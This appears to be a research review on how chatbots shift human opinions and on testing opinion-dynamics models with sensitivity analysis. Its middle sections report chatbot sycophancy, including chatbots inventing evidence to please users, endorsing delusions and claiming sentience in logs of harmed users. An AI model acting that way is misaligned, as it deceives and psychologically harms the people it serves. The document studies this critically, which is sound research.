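The experiments on party and nationality compare one AI with another, but *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) also compares AI with human sources. Participants saw sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces in a set were on average more sad or more happy. The first group answered "more sad" for 53 per cent of the sets, when the correct figure was 50. An image-recognition program trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, answering "more sad" for 65 per cent.

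New participants then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer before seeing the program's. They answered "more sad" 50 per cent of the time before they saw any of the program's answers and 61 per cent of the time in the last block of trials, about three quarters of the way to the program's 65 per cent. People who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased. People who saw the program's answers but thought they came from a person did, though less than those who knew the source was an AI.

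Ordinary anchored averaging could still explain the gradual rise, even though under that rule all the movement happens after the first message. Each trial reveals only one answer, so participants needed many trials to learn how the program tended to answer. They could have been learning its position slowly while anchoring to their own. Longer exposure would help to test this, because anchored participants would level off before reaching 65 per cent.

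The AI label doesn't have the same effect on every question. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced their belief by about 20 per cent on average, even among people who considered the belief important to their identity. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that such conversations also work when people think the AI is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. People may defer to a machine when they classify faces and still judge its arguments about vaccines much as they would judge a person's, so a modeller can't assume the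 same "AI bonus" for both tasks.

### How long the change lasts

In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, the reduction in conspiracy beliefs showed no sign of fading after two months, as plain averaging would predict. In other experiments, policy views drifted back, as they would if people stayed anchored to their initial views. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

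The difference may be because Costello's chatbot answered each person's own reasons for her belief. Someone who learns that her main piece of evidence is false may have no reason to return to her old belief, whereas someone who hears thirty claims about housing policy may forget most of them and keep the concerns that shaped her original opinion.

The small remainder matters for long-run forecasts. Suppose a user is 50 points away from an AI's position and each conversation leaves a lasting shift of 3.8 per cent of the remaining gap, which is 1.9 points the first time. These lasting shifts alone would halve the gap after 18 conversations. At the ends of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining effect (0.4 and 3.3 points), it would take 86 and 10 conversations respectively. If the user's anchor were completely fixed, repeated conversations would never halve the gap. Hackenburg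 and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, so we can't use their follow-up to choose between these forecasts. The follow-up also doesn't show that the remaining 1.9 points are permanent.

### Which rules these results count against

| Setting | Rules the results count against | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One political conversation with a chatbot | Bounded confidence with a narrow limit; repulsion as the usual response | The most distant opponents may react differently |
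| A chatbot linked to the opposing party | Repulsion by group as the usual response; rules that ignore the source | Identity protection and Bayesian distrust both remain possible |
| Factual corrections | Backfire as the usual response | Some people may still move away |
| A month of posts from political opponents | Averaging, for Republicans | Repulsion and biased assimilation could both explain the shift |
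| Policy views months after a conversation | Plain averaging with no fading | The remaining effect may also fade |

These results are mostly averages, which can hide people who move the other way. If one participant in ten moved 10 points away from the AI and the other nine moved 11.6 points towards it, the average shift would still be 9.4 points towards it. Under an averaging rule, the tenth person would eventually agree with everyone else, but if the AI repels her, she could stay at the far end of the scale however persuasive it becomes.

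## What usage data from deployed chatbots can show

Records of ordinary chatbot use cover many more people than most experiments, and for much longer. But they contain what people typed, which may differ from what they believe, and nobody assigned those people to different chatbots at random.

### A year of conversations on WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of a human-AI feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models through a ChatGPT mirror site over a year. They expected the range of ideas in users' messages to narrow over time, and to narrow faster after each switch to a newer model version, because developers train newer versions on more recent human data.

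To measure that range, a language model listed the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all. A clustering program then arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the bottom and broad groups at the top. Most of the analysis uses the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which the paper calls value-laden. For any two concepts, the program finds the smallest cluster that contains both. "Lineage diversity" averages over random pairs:

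- diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / cluster size) / log(tree size)

The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. It is very sensitive to repetition because it is based on an average over pairs of concepts, in which an identical pair counts as 5.4 million and an unrelated pair as 1. If a single concept made up 2 per cent of all mentions and everything else was unrelated, the score would be about 0.5. A news story that many users asked about could therefore lower the score a lot, even if nobody's other interests had narrowed.

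| Test | Result for value-laden concepts | Results with five other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Fell | Broadly the same |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5-turbo | Rose | Mixed |
| Slope at the switch to GPT-4-0125-preview | Turned downwards | Broadly the same |
| Slope at the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Turned downwards | Broadly the same |
| Slope at the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Turned downwards | Significant for only one |
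| Effect of version switches on individual heavy users | Negative, not significant (p = 0.07) | All negative, two significant |

In the GPT-3.5-turbo data, diversity fell over time when Qiu and colleagues analyzed all conversations but rose when they left out templated messages, which probably came from people using the site to run their own software.

The slope tests use regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a version switch and another to the data after it, then checks whether the slope changes on that date. Most other influences, such as a growing user base, change gradually, so they shouldn't bend the curve on a particular day. The paper's abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", but this test detects a change in the trend, which can happen without a drop on the day itself.

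Even a real bend at a version switch might not come from a feedback loop. Users may change what they ask because the new version answers some questions better, refuses others or writes longer replies, rather than because it has learned from people's beliefs. Comparing versions trained on newer human data with versions that differ only in other ways would help to separate these explanations.

The user-level regressions covered 181 to 272 of the heaviest users, depending on the measure. They controlled for each user's identity, the date, language and other factors. The two significant results had p-values of 0.030 and 0.035, but a standard correction for six tests would require a value below about 0.008. Both results rely on the same division of concepts into topics, so they aren't independent evidence.

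Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the declines. They acknowledge that other events could have affected the trends, and that users may have moved some kinds of tasks between GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. Diversity fell with use among heavy users but rose among light users, which they attribute partly to users quitting when they found the chatbot unhelpful. They also had no GPT-4 data for four months of the year.

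### Topics are not beliefs

The concepts don't record what users think about them, which is a bigger problem for testing an updating rule. In an example from the paper's instructions to the language model, a user asks what "reality shifting" is (the supposed ability to move one's mind into another reality) and whether any government has studied it. The correct output lists "reality shifting", "government" and related concepts such as "conspiracy theory", but doesn't indicate whether the user believes in reality shifting.

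Suppose Ana and Eli hold opposite views on closing streets to cars. If they both ask a chatbot about it, they contribute the same concept. If the chatbot then brings them into complete agreement, conceptual diversity stays the same. If Ana also starts asking about bus timetables, conceptual diversity may rise, although her view on street closures hasn't changed. We therefore can't infer from the WildChat trends whether people's opinions converged, let alone whether they did so by averaging or by Bayesian updating.

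### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Other logs contain clearer statements of belief, but from a very unusual group of people. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. The researchers found these users through a survey, a support group and journalists, and left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. Where they could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, which is no longer current.

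The team read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, such as "the user expresses isolation" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A language model then read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. The team checked 560 of these decisions by hand, and the model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78 per cent of them. Agreement was much lower for some codes, including the one for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities.

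The paper's introduction puts the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 80 per cent, but the caption of the chart it refers to gives more than 70 per cent. Neither figure can be used as the probability of sycophancy in Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian model, where a sycophantic chatbot picks or invents evidence to please its user. Moore and colleagues also count a message as sycophantic if it summarises what the user said to show understanding, as 36 per cent of chatbot messages did, even though a chatbot could do that and then disagree.

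These logs leave out users who came to no harm, so they can't show how often users become deluded, or whether chatbots were more sycophantic towards those who did. If chatbots were just as sycophantic towards everyone else, sycophancy alone wouldn't explain why these 19 people became deluded.

Selecting people by outcome can also make them appear to follow an updating rule that they don't follow. Suppose 1,024 users' confidence in some strange idea goes up or down at random each week, whatever the chatbot says. After ten weeks, we would expect one of them to have had ten increases in a row. If only that person joined a study, the logs would show their confidence rising steadily alongside constant encouragement from the chatbot, although the encouragement had no effect.

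*The Dynamics of Delusion*, the follow-up study, examines the order of messages in logs from 19 such users. Its best-fitting model, in which user and chatbot influence each other, estimates that a user's delusional message has a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on the user is weaker but lasts longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated effect on what it wrote next, so a chatbot that stopped mirroring its user might still continue a delusion it had already endorsed.

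This analysis doesn't identify an updating rule either. The statistical model gives each user a fixed baseline tendency to write delusional messages and assumes that all influence fades exponentially. If the delusional messages stopped, the model would predict a return to that baseline, much as anchored averaging would. But the return is built into the model, and the paper didn't test an alternative in which a user's baseline shifts permanently. The paper also cautions that its labels describe messages, not beliefs, and that the order of messages doesn't prove cause.

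### Why population totals rarely identify the rule

Surveying people directly would avoid having to infer their beliefs from messages, but even perfect surveys of a whole population often can't identify the updating rule. Suppose an AI states the mean view in a large town, and a survey then finds that 64 per cent of the original variance in views remains. At least four explanations fit this result, and they lead to different forecasts. In the explanations that involve averaging, the AI's stated view has a weight of 0.2.

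| Explanation | Retained diversity after ten more rounds | What happens if the AI is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with only one round so far | 0.7% | Stays at 64% |
| Anchored averaging, with an anchor weight of 0.8 | 64% | Returns to 100% |
| 36% of people adopt the AI's view, the rest ignore it | 64% | Stays at 64% |
| Averaging, with 39% of residents replaced each round | 64% | Rises towards 100% as newcomers arrive |

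A second survey after ten more rounds would rule out only the first explanation. Telling the other three apart would require following individuals, as with the half-and-half town.

A population can look unchanged even after most of its members have changed their minds. Suppose each of the five townspeople has a personal assistant that always states one position: 0.9 for Ana, 0.7 for Ben, 0.5 for Chloe, 0.3 for Dev and 0.1 for Eli. If they update by averaging and hear only their own assistant, each person ends up with their assistant's view. The town still has one person at each of the five original positions, so its mean and retained diversity are unchanged, but the townspeople have moved by an average of 0.48, almost half the scale.

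Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, prove a general version of this result for anchored users of a recommender system. In their simplest case, the system picks one recommendation at random for each user and keeps repeating it. If c is the share of a user's final view that comes from her original view, then

- final view = c × original view + (1 − c) × recommendation

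When the recommendations have the same bell-shaped distribution as the users' original views, retained diversity is c² + (1 − c)², which is 68 per cent for both c = 0.2 and c = 0.8. If the original variance is 0.080, as in the test case, a typical user moves by 0.08 when c = 0.2 and by 0.32 when c = 0.8. Researchers who surveyed only the final distribution couldn't distinguish a population that has barely responded to the system from one that has mostly adopted its recommendations.

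In their simulations, the recommender also tried new content at intervals and otherwise repeated whatever had been closest to the user's opinion. When anchors were weak, the settings where individual opinions changed most tended to be those where the overall distribution of opinions changed least. This pattern faded as the anchors became stronger.

The model describes recommenders that show different content to different people, so it applies better to personal assistants than to a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. If everyone in the town moved towards one position, the spread of views would shrink and a survey would detect it. As assistants become more personalized, population surveys may become less useful for measuring how much people are changing.

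### Measuring the same people repeatedly

To identify an updating rule, researchers need to measure the same people's views on the same question several times while randomly varying what the AI tells them. The variation has to be random because people otherwise choose their chatbots and steer the conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 500 people could try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In ordinary usage data, the people who hear the most agreement may therefore be those who wanted it most.

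Another of their experiments, which has nearly the right design, randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks and answered questions after each session. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became more inclined to ask the AI for advice relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early and persisted.

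Users' certainty in their own perspectives stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, and it didn't differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. This doesn't clearly contradict the Bayesian model of sycophancy, in which agreement can make a user more and more certain, because the model describes a long conversation about one factual question. Participants in this experiment instead chose from 16 personal topics, and the chatbot remembered nothing from one session to the next. The experiment also didn't track views on a fixed question, so it can't distinguish averaging from anchored averaging.

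Other recent trials have some of the necessary features. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had participants talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, but it randomized the topic of conversation and measured whether people preferred to talk to an AI or a human. In a longitudinal study, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) randomly assigned Democrats to talk to a chatbot playing a typical Republican or to one that debated cats versus dogs, but each conversation lasted only five minutes.

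Researchers would also have to ask people what they thought the AI's position was. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found a noticeable gap between the position an AI took and the position participants thought it took. If Ana thinks a chatbot at 0.5 is arguing for 0.9 and she moves away from it, her move could look like repulsion at a short distance even though the distance she perceived was much larger. A chat log contains only the AI's words, so it can't show this misunderstanding.

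Qiu and colleagues suggest running randomized experiments outside the laboratory. AI companies could vary their own chatbots' behavior, and independent researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. For example, a company could give a new version to a random half of its consenting users a few months early and ask both halves the same few opinion questions every month. Random assignment would avoid the confounding in the WildChat comparison, although any difference between the halves could still come from some other feature of the new version. To measure an updating rule, the company would also need to vary the position the chatbot takes on those questions.

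*The Dynamics of Delusion* points out that deliberately making a chatbot more sycophantic to study delusions would be unethical. Making it less sycophantic than usual for a randomly chosen group of users would be easier to defend, and would provide the comparison group that the logs of harmed users lack.

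## How to test whether a prediction depends on the updating rule

Until experiments like these identify how people respond to chatbots, a modeller can at least run the same forecast under several updating rules and see whether it changes. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each uncertain assumption contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. Most of its methods are for numerical inputs, such as the weight people give to an AI, but averaging and anchored averaging are different equations. A result that depends on the choice of equation is structurally sensitive. A predicted outcome that disappears under an equally defensible rule is an artifact of the modelling.

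### From a claim to a set of runs

Suppose a modeller claims that disagreement about street closures in a large town will end if an AI tells everyone the town's average view. She first needs an outcome she can compute, such as retained diversity eventually falling below 5 per cent, and she should choose it before she sees any results. In the test case, bounded confidence and repulsion looked alike by one measure and different by another, so someone who picked the measure afterwards could make the two rules appear to agree or disagree.

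She then lists the updating rules and parameter ranges that the evidence leaves open for this setting. For instance, experiments with a single political conversation suggest that repulsion isn't people's usual response, but they can't distinguish averaging from anchored averaging. Finally, she runs the model with many combinations of these rules and parameter values and reports those in which the claim fails.

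Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) describe a similar procedure in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, for simulations in which many individuals follow rules of behaviour. They treat the choice of rule as a categorical factor and combine each rule with several values of each numerical parameter. They tried this on the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of organizations in which people, problems, solutions and opportunities to decide meet by chance, and measured the share of decisions that solved a problem.

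Three of the ten factors were rules, and the other seven were numbers. The rules set whether people, problems and solutions had access to every decision or only to those that matched their importance. The researchers ran each of the 11,664 combinations 100 times. The access rule for problems affected the outcome more than any of the numbers did, so an analysis of the numbers alone would have missed the most important assumption. Few modellers are this thorough. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a survey of simulation papers from 2009 and 2010 in which at least three quarters contained no serious sensitivity analysis.

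### Why one change at a time is not enough

Suppose that the townspeople update either by averaging with a step of 0.2 or by anchored averaging with an anchor weight of 0.8. The population is either closed or open, with 5 per cent of residents replaced in each round by newcomers who haven't heard the AI. Long-run retained diversity is then:

| | Closed population | Open population |
|---|---|---|
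| Averaging | 0 | 0.128 |
| Anchored averaging | 0.640 | 0.658 |

The turnover formula gives 0.128. With anchors, the 95 per cent who stay keep 0.64 of the original variance and the newcomers have all of it, which gives 0.95 × 0.64 + 0.05 = 0.658.

Suppose a modeller claims that some diversity always survives, and tests this by changing one assumption at a time. Her baseline is an open population with anchors. If she replaces the anchors with averaging, 12.8 per cent of the diversity survives. If she keeps the anchors but closes the population, 64 per cent survives. She might then call the claim robust, but it fails with averaging in a closed population, which she never tested.

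Changing one assumption at a time misses more combinations as the number of assumptions grows. With ten two-way choices, a baseline and ten single changes cover 11 of the 1,024 combinations. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) make the same point about numerical ranges in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. If ten numbers can each vary, their possible combinations form a ten-dimensional cube with the baseline at its centre. Changing one number at a time tests only points within the largest sphere that fits in the cube, and that sphere fills only 0.25 per cent of it. The method never tests the corners, where several numbers are extreme at once.

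Changing one factor at a time is enough if a model is linear, because each factor then has the same effect whatever the others are. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one in ten. Yet about a third of the papers changed factors one at a time, while 41 per cent varied them together. The researchers suggest that modellers like to change one factor at a time because the results are easy to interpret and because programs often crash when several inputs are extreme. Extreme inputs are still worth trying together, because the crashes often expose programming errors.

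### First-order and total indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of an outcome among the assumptions that produce it. They require the modeller to vary the factors independently of one another. Each factor has two indices:

- first-order index = variance of the average outcomes at the factor's different settings / total variance
- total index = average variance that remains when every other factor is fixed / total variance

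A factor's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the factor's correct setting. Its total index also includes the variance from interactions, where the factor's effect depends on the other factors.

The four results in the table have a variance of 0.0877. The average outcome is 0.064 under averaging and 0.649 under anchored averaging. These two averages have a variance of 0.0856, so the rule's first-order index is 0.0856/0.0877, or about 0.976. The averages for closed and open populations are 0.320 and 0.393, so the index for openness is 0.015. The remaining share of the variance, 0.009, comes from the interaction between the rule and openness, because turnover adds 0.128 to retained diversity under averaging but only 0.018 under anchored averaging.

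The table below repeats the calculation with one thing changed in each row.

| Outcome or assumption | Rule alone | Openness alone | Interaction | Total index, rule | Total index, openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run retained diversity | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.985 | 0.024 |
| Whether any diversity survives | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Retained diversity after one round | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
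| Long run, with turnover of 20% instead of 5% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Long run, with an anchor weight of 0.2 instead of 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The first two rows use the same four runs. If the outcome is whether any diversity survives, closed averaging scores 0 and the other three combinations score 1, so the rule, openness and their interaction each account for a third of the variance. Openness matters little to how much diversity remains, but it matters as much as the rule to whether any remains. Calling a model "insensitive to turnover" therefore means little without specifying the outcome.

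The last row shows why the total index is needed. With weak anchors, switching from averaging to anchored averaging raises retained diversity from 0 to 0.04 in the closed population. The same switch lowers it from 0.128 to 0.088 in the open population, because weakly anchored newcomers move 80 per cent of the way to the mean in their first round. The two effects cancel, so the rule's first-order index is almost zero even though the rule changes retained diversity in both populations. A modeller who looked only at first-order indices would wrongly conclude that the choice of rule doesn't matter.

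Estimating Sobol indices takes many model runs. The usual sampling scheme needs N × (Q + 2) combinations of factor values for Q factors, where N is the base sample size, often several hundred or more. In *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, Rohr and Nardini (2025) needed 6,144 combinations for ten parameters of a tumour simulation.

Morris screening needs fewer model runs. The modeller picks a random combination of assumptions, changes one factor, records how much the outcome changes, and then changes the next factor. She repeats this from other random starting points. A factor with a large average effect is important, and one whose effect varies widely either interacts with other factors or has a nonlinear effect. She should average the absolute values of the effects so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. In the weak-anchor example, the rule's effects of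 +0.04 and −0.04 would otherwise average to zero.

Saltelli and colleagues count Morris screening as a global method because it samples many starting points, whereas Rohr and Nardini warn that it ignores interactions and can mislead in complex models. Effects that vary between starting points are a sign of interaction, but they don't identify which factors are involved. Morris screening is therefore best for shortening a long list of assumptions before a fuller analysis of those that remain.

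### Random runs, tipping points and run length

Many co-evolution models are simulations with random events, so two runs with identical assumptions can end differently. Averaging over repeated runs can hide these differences. If chance moves an evenly split group to 0.1 in half the runs and to 0.9 in the rest, the average is 0.5, a view that nobody holds at the end of any run. The share of runs that end at an extreme would be a better outcome to analyse.

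Tipping points make the indices depend heavily on the range over which a parameter is varied. In the test case, the final variance jumps when γ, which sets how quickly influence falls with distance, passes 2.5. A modeller who varied γ from 0 to 2.4 would find no effect, while one who varied it from 2 to 3 would find a large one. A plot of the outcome against γ alone, over a wide range, would show this jump and another at 5, which a single index can't show. It is therefore useful to start by changing one factor at a time. Rohr and Nardini cite a comparison that supports this, in which one-at-a-time methods helped to link parameter values to patterns of behaviour, while Sobol indices blurred those patterns by averaging over the whole range.

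When a model has several kinds of end state, the assumptions that determine which one occurs may differ from those that determine its details. *The Use of Surrogate Models to Analyse Agent-Based Models* first maps the boundaries between kinds of behaviour, then fits the quantities within each region. In its three case studies, including a simulation of the Philippine tuna fishery, different parameters mattered for the two steps. A modeller of opinions could likewise first ask what determines whether opinions reach consensus, fragment or polarize, and then what determines how far apart the camps are.

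If a modeller doesn't know the possible end states in advance, she can use a clustering program to group similar runs and then look up which assumptions produced each group. Rohr and Nardini found four recurring patterns of tumour growth this way. They also checked whether repeated runs with the same parameters fell into the same group, which shows how much the pattern depends on the assumptions rather than on chance.

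Run length can reverse the ranking of openness and the updating rule. After one round, averaging and anchored averaging give identical results in the town, so openness explains all the variance and the rule explains none, as the third row of the table above shows. After two rounds, the rule explains 98 per cent. In a simulation of poverty, Dupont and Roy (2024), *Emergent poverty traps and inequality at multiple levels impedes social mobility*, also found important differences in sensitivity indices between time scales, and between outcomes for individuals, communities and the whole population.

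There is also no natural distance between updating rules such as averaging and repulsion, so the modeller can't estimate the effect of a small step from one to the other and has to run every rule on the list. Some parameters, such as the limit in bounded confidence, exist only under one rule and therefore can't vary independently of it. The modeller can handle this by treating each rule and its parameters as a package, drawing the rule first and then its parameters. The index for the package then covers both the choice of rule and the uncertainty about its parameters. To separate these, she has to repeat the analysis within each rule.

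### Analyses of influence models

Maciel and Martins (2019), in *Ideologically Motivated Biases in a Multiple Issues Opinion Model*, come closest to testing how the updating rule changes a sensitivity analysis. Their simulated people hold opinions on up to ten issues and move towards a speaker's opinion on one of them, but less so the less they trust the speaker. Trust falls with distance, and the paper compares three ways of measuring that distance:

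- between the listener's and the speaker's opinions on the issue
- between their average opinions over all issues
- between the speaker's opinion on the issue and the listener's average opinion

For each version, they calculated Sobol indices for six parameters. The first outcome was how widely people's average opinions differed. Uncertainty, the parameter that sets how much distance people tolerate, had the most influence on this outcome under all three rules. The second outcome was how much people varied in the consistency of their own opinions across issues. Uncertainty had the most influence on it under the first rule but hardly any under the other two, where random changes of opinion had most of the effect. Measuring uncertainty more precisely would therefore improve a forecast of the second outcome only if people judge speakers issue by issue.

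The analysis gives no index for the trust rule itself, because Maciel and Martins analysed each version separately. Combining the runs and adding the rule as a factor would give one. They also found that stubborn people made no difference, whereas committed minorities have large effects in other models. The set-up may explain this difference, since at most 10 per cent of people were stubborn, each on a single issue, and they shared no position to which they could draw the others.

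The number of issues also had a sizeable index, mostly because strong polarization occurred only when there was one issue. The paper attributes this to how the starting opinions were drawn, since people who are extreme on every issue become rare as issues are added. A large index can therefore come from an incidental choice in setting up the simulation.

Ciampaglia used Sobol indices to measure how ten parameters of his bounded-confidence model of a wiki affect the average time that editors stay. In the model, editors leave sooner if they rarely find pages close to their own style.

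| Parameter | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence limit | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Expected stay of an editor who always finds agreement | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Each of the other eight | about 0 | 0.03 or less |

The confidence limit affected the average stay far more than how often people edited, how fast the community grew or how popular the pages were. But all the runs used bounded confidence, so the analysis can't show whether another updating rule would change the average stay. At high confidence limits, the average also doesn't show the split between editors who leave quickly and those who stay for a long time.

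To save computing time, Ciampaglia ran the simulation at only 50 combinations of the ten parameters, ten times each. He then fitted a statistical approximation, called an emulator, and calculated the indices from it. Fifty combinations are few for ten parameters, and any error in the emulator carries over into the indices. The gap between 0.73 and 0.03 is probably too wide for this error to matter, but differences among the eight minor parameters are not reliable. Some of their first-order indices are slightly negative, which is impossible for a share of variance and reflects estimation error. He also discarded the first two simulated years, so the ranking applies to an established community. As he notes, other parameters might matter more while a community is forming.

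The feedback loop between AI models and their training data is the subject of Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*. The paper treats synthetic text as an infection that passes from AI models to collections of data and back. Contamination persists if the reproduction number R₀ is above 1:

- R₀ = √(βD × βM / ((γD + μD) × (γM + μM)))

Here βD and βM are the rates at which data and models become contaminated, γD is the rate at which people detect and remove contaminated data, and γM is the rate at which developers retrain models on clean data. The μ terms are the rates at which old data and models drop out of use. From 7,168 evaluations of the formula, Wang obtained total indices of 0.324 for γD, 0.280 for βD, 0.277 for γM, 0.204 for βM, and 0.032 or less for the μ terms. Wang therefore identifies detection as the assumption that most affects the formula's result.

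That ranking comes from the assumed ranges. A 1 per cent fall in βD always lowers R₀ by about 0.5 per cent, while a 1 per cent rise in detection (γD) lowers it by about 0.42 per cent at the paper's baseline values. Apart from sampling error, detection can rank above βD only because its assumed range is relatively wider. Likewise, βD and βM enter the formula in the same way, so only their ranges can explain why one index is 0.280 and the other 0.204. Wang acknowledges that the ranking depends on the formula and the ranges and does not measure the real AI ecosystem. The model also contains no human beliefs, so its indices can't show how much an updating rule matters.

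### Ranges, weights and shared mistakes

A Sobol index depends on the ranges the modeller chose as well as on the model. In the town, raising turnover in the open population from 5 to 20 per cent cuts the rule's first-order index from 0.98 to 0.72, with the same equations. Borgonovo and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own result, because they varied some numbers only slightly, such as people's maximum ability, which ranged from 8 to 10. Wider ranges might have made the numbers look more important relative to the rules.

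Modellers may also have a motive for choosing narrow ranges. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's concern that an honest analysis often produces an inconveniently wide spread of results, which tempts people to "massage" the uncertainty in the inputs. In the town, retained diversity ranges from 0 to 66 per cent. Dropping anchored averaging would narrow this to between 0 and 13 per cent, making the forecast look much more precise without any new evidence.

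The share of rules that support a claim also depends on which rules the modeller lists. If she lists only averaging and anchored averaging, diversity survives in a closed population under half the rules. If she adds two more versions of anchoring, it survives under three quarters of them. This share is therefore not the probability that the claim is true. To calculate that probability, she would have to say how likely each rule is, and few experiments give her grounds for that.

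Stating where a claim fails avoids much of this problem, because the boundary doesn't move when the ranges or weights change. For the claim that retained diversity falls below 5 per cent, the boundaries in the town are:

- averaging with a step of 0.2: the claim fails if at least 1.9 per cent of residents are new in each round
- anchored averaging in a closed population: it fails if the anchor weight is above 0.22
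- anchored averaging with 1 per cent turnover: it fails if the anchor weight is above 0.20

These boundaries also show what an experiment would have to measure. If it showed that people's anchor weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, the claim would fail regardless of turnover, and the experiment would not need to estimate the weight more precisely.

Agreement among models only weakly supports a prediction if the models share a mistake. All four combinations in the town assume that people respond to the AI's position and ignore its arguments. If the number of claims a chatbot makes matters more, as the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, all four could be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Philosophers disagree about how much support agreement among simplified models can provide. But if ten models in which nobody arrives or leaves all predict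 consensus, their agreement clearly provides little support for predicting consensus in a town with newcomers. Adding a model in which people arrive and leave would test that prediction better than adding another with a closed population.

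## Whether simple models can inform alignment decisions

Suppose that a developer is choosing what its AI should tell the five townspeople about closing streets to cars. The AI could state the group's mean view, as in the test case. Or it could meet each person halfway by stating the midpoint between her current view and the mean, so that Ana (0.1) first hears 0.3 and Eli (0.9) first hears 0.7. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, involves many choices like this. From a starting variance of 0.080, the two designs lead to these final variances:

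| Rule | AI states the mean | AI meets each person halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 | 0 |
| Anchored averaging | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Bounded confidence | 0.064 | 0 |
| Repulsion | 0.100 | 0 |

The halfway design halves the distance between each person and the message she hears, which has a different effect under each rule:

- Averaging: a person closes a fifth of half the gap, so a tenth of her distance from the mean disappears in each round. Everyone still ends at 0.5, but it takes about twice as long.
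- Anchored averaging: her next view is 0.8 × her original view + 0.1 × her current view + 0.1 × the mean. Once her view stops changing, her distance from the mean is 0.8/0.9, or 8/9, of what it was originally. The variance is (8/9)² × 0.080, or 0.063.
- Bounded confidence: Ana's first message is only 0.2 away, which is within her limit of 0.25. She follows it, as does Eli, and everyone converges.
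- Repulsion: at a distance of 0.2, the weight 1 − 4 × 0.2 is still positive, so the message attracts Ana. She moves slowly at first and needs about 18 rounds to halve her distance from the mean.

The halfway design preserves more diversity than stating the mean under anchored averaging, but less under bounded confidence and repulsion. Under averaging, both designs end in consensus, though after ten rounds the halfway design has kept 12 per cent of the variance and stating the mean has kept 1 per cent.

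Even a developer who knew the rule would have to decide whether diversity is desirable. A council that needs a plan most residents can accept may welcome a variance of 0, but a resident who fears that her minority view will vanish would not. More diversity isn't always better either, since the variance of 0.100 under repulsion means that Ana and Eli have moved to the ends of the scale. The developer also has to consider honesty, because an AI that presents the midpoint as the town's average misinforms everyone except Chloe. This problem exists under every updating rule, and calculating the variance would not reveal it.

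### What a simple model can show

A single run of a model can refute the claim that something is impossible. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) calls this how-possibly modelling. The paper's example is Brian Skyrms's reply to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that words can't acquire conventional meanings unless some linguistic convention already exists. Skyrms presented models in which signals acquire meaning through simple learning, and he didn't have to show that his conditions were common. Likewise, the test case refutes the idea that an AI can't polarize anyone if it accurately reports the average view.

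In a 2018 paper on toy models, the philosophers Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann distinguish models embedded in a well-confirmed theory from autonomous ones. An embedded model can help explain how something actually happens, while an autonomous one often explains only how it could happen. A simple model of a planet's orbit is embedded in Newtonian mechanics. Co-evolution models have no comparable theory of how people change their minds, so they are autonomous.

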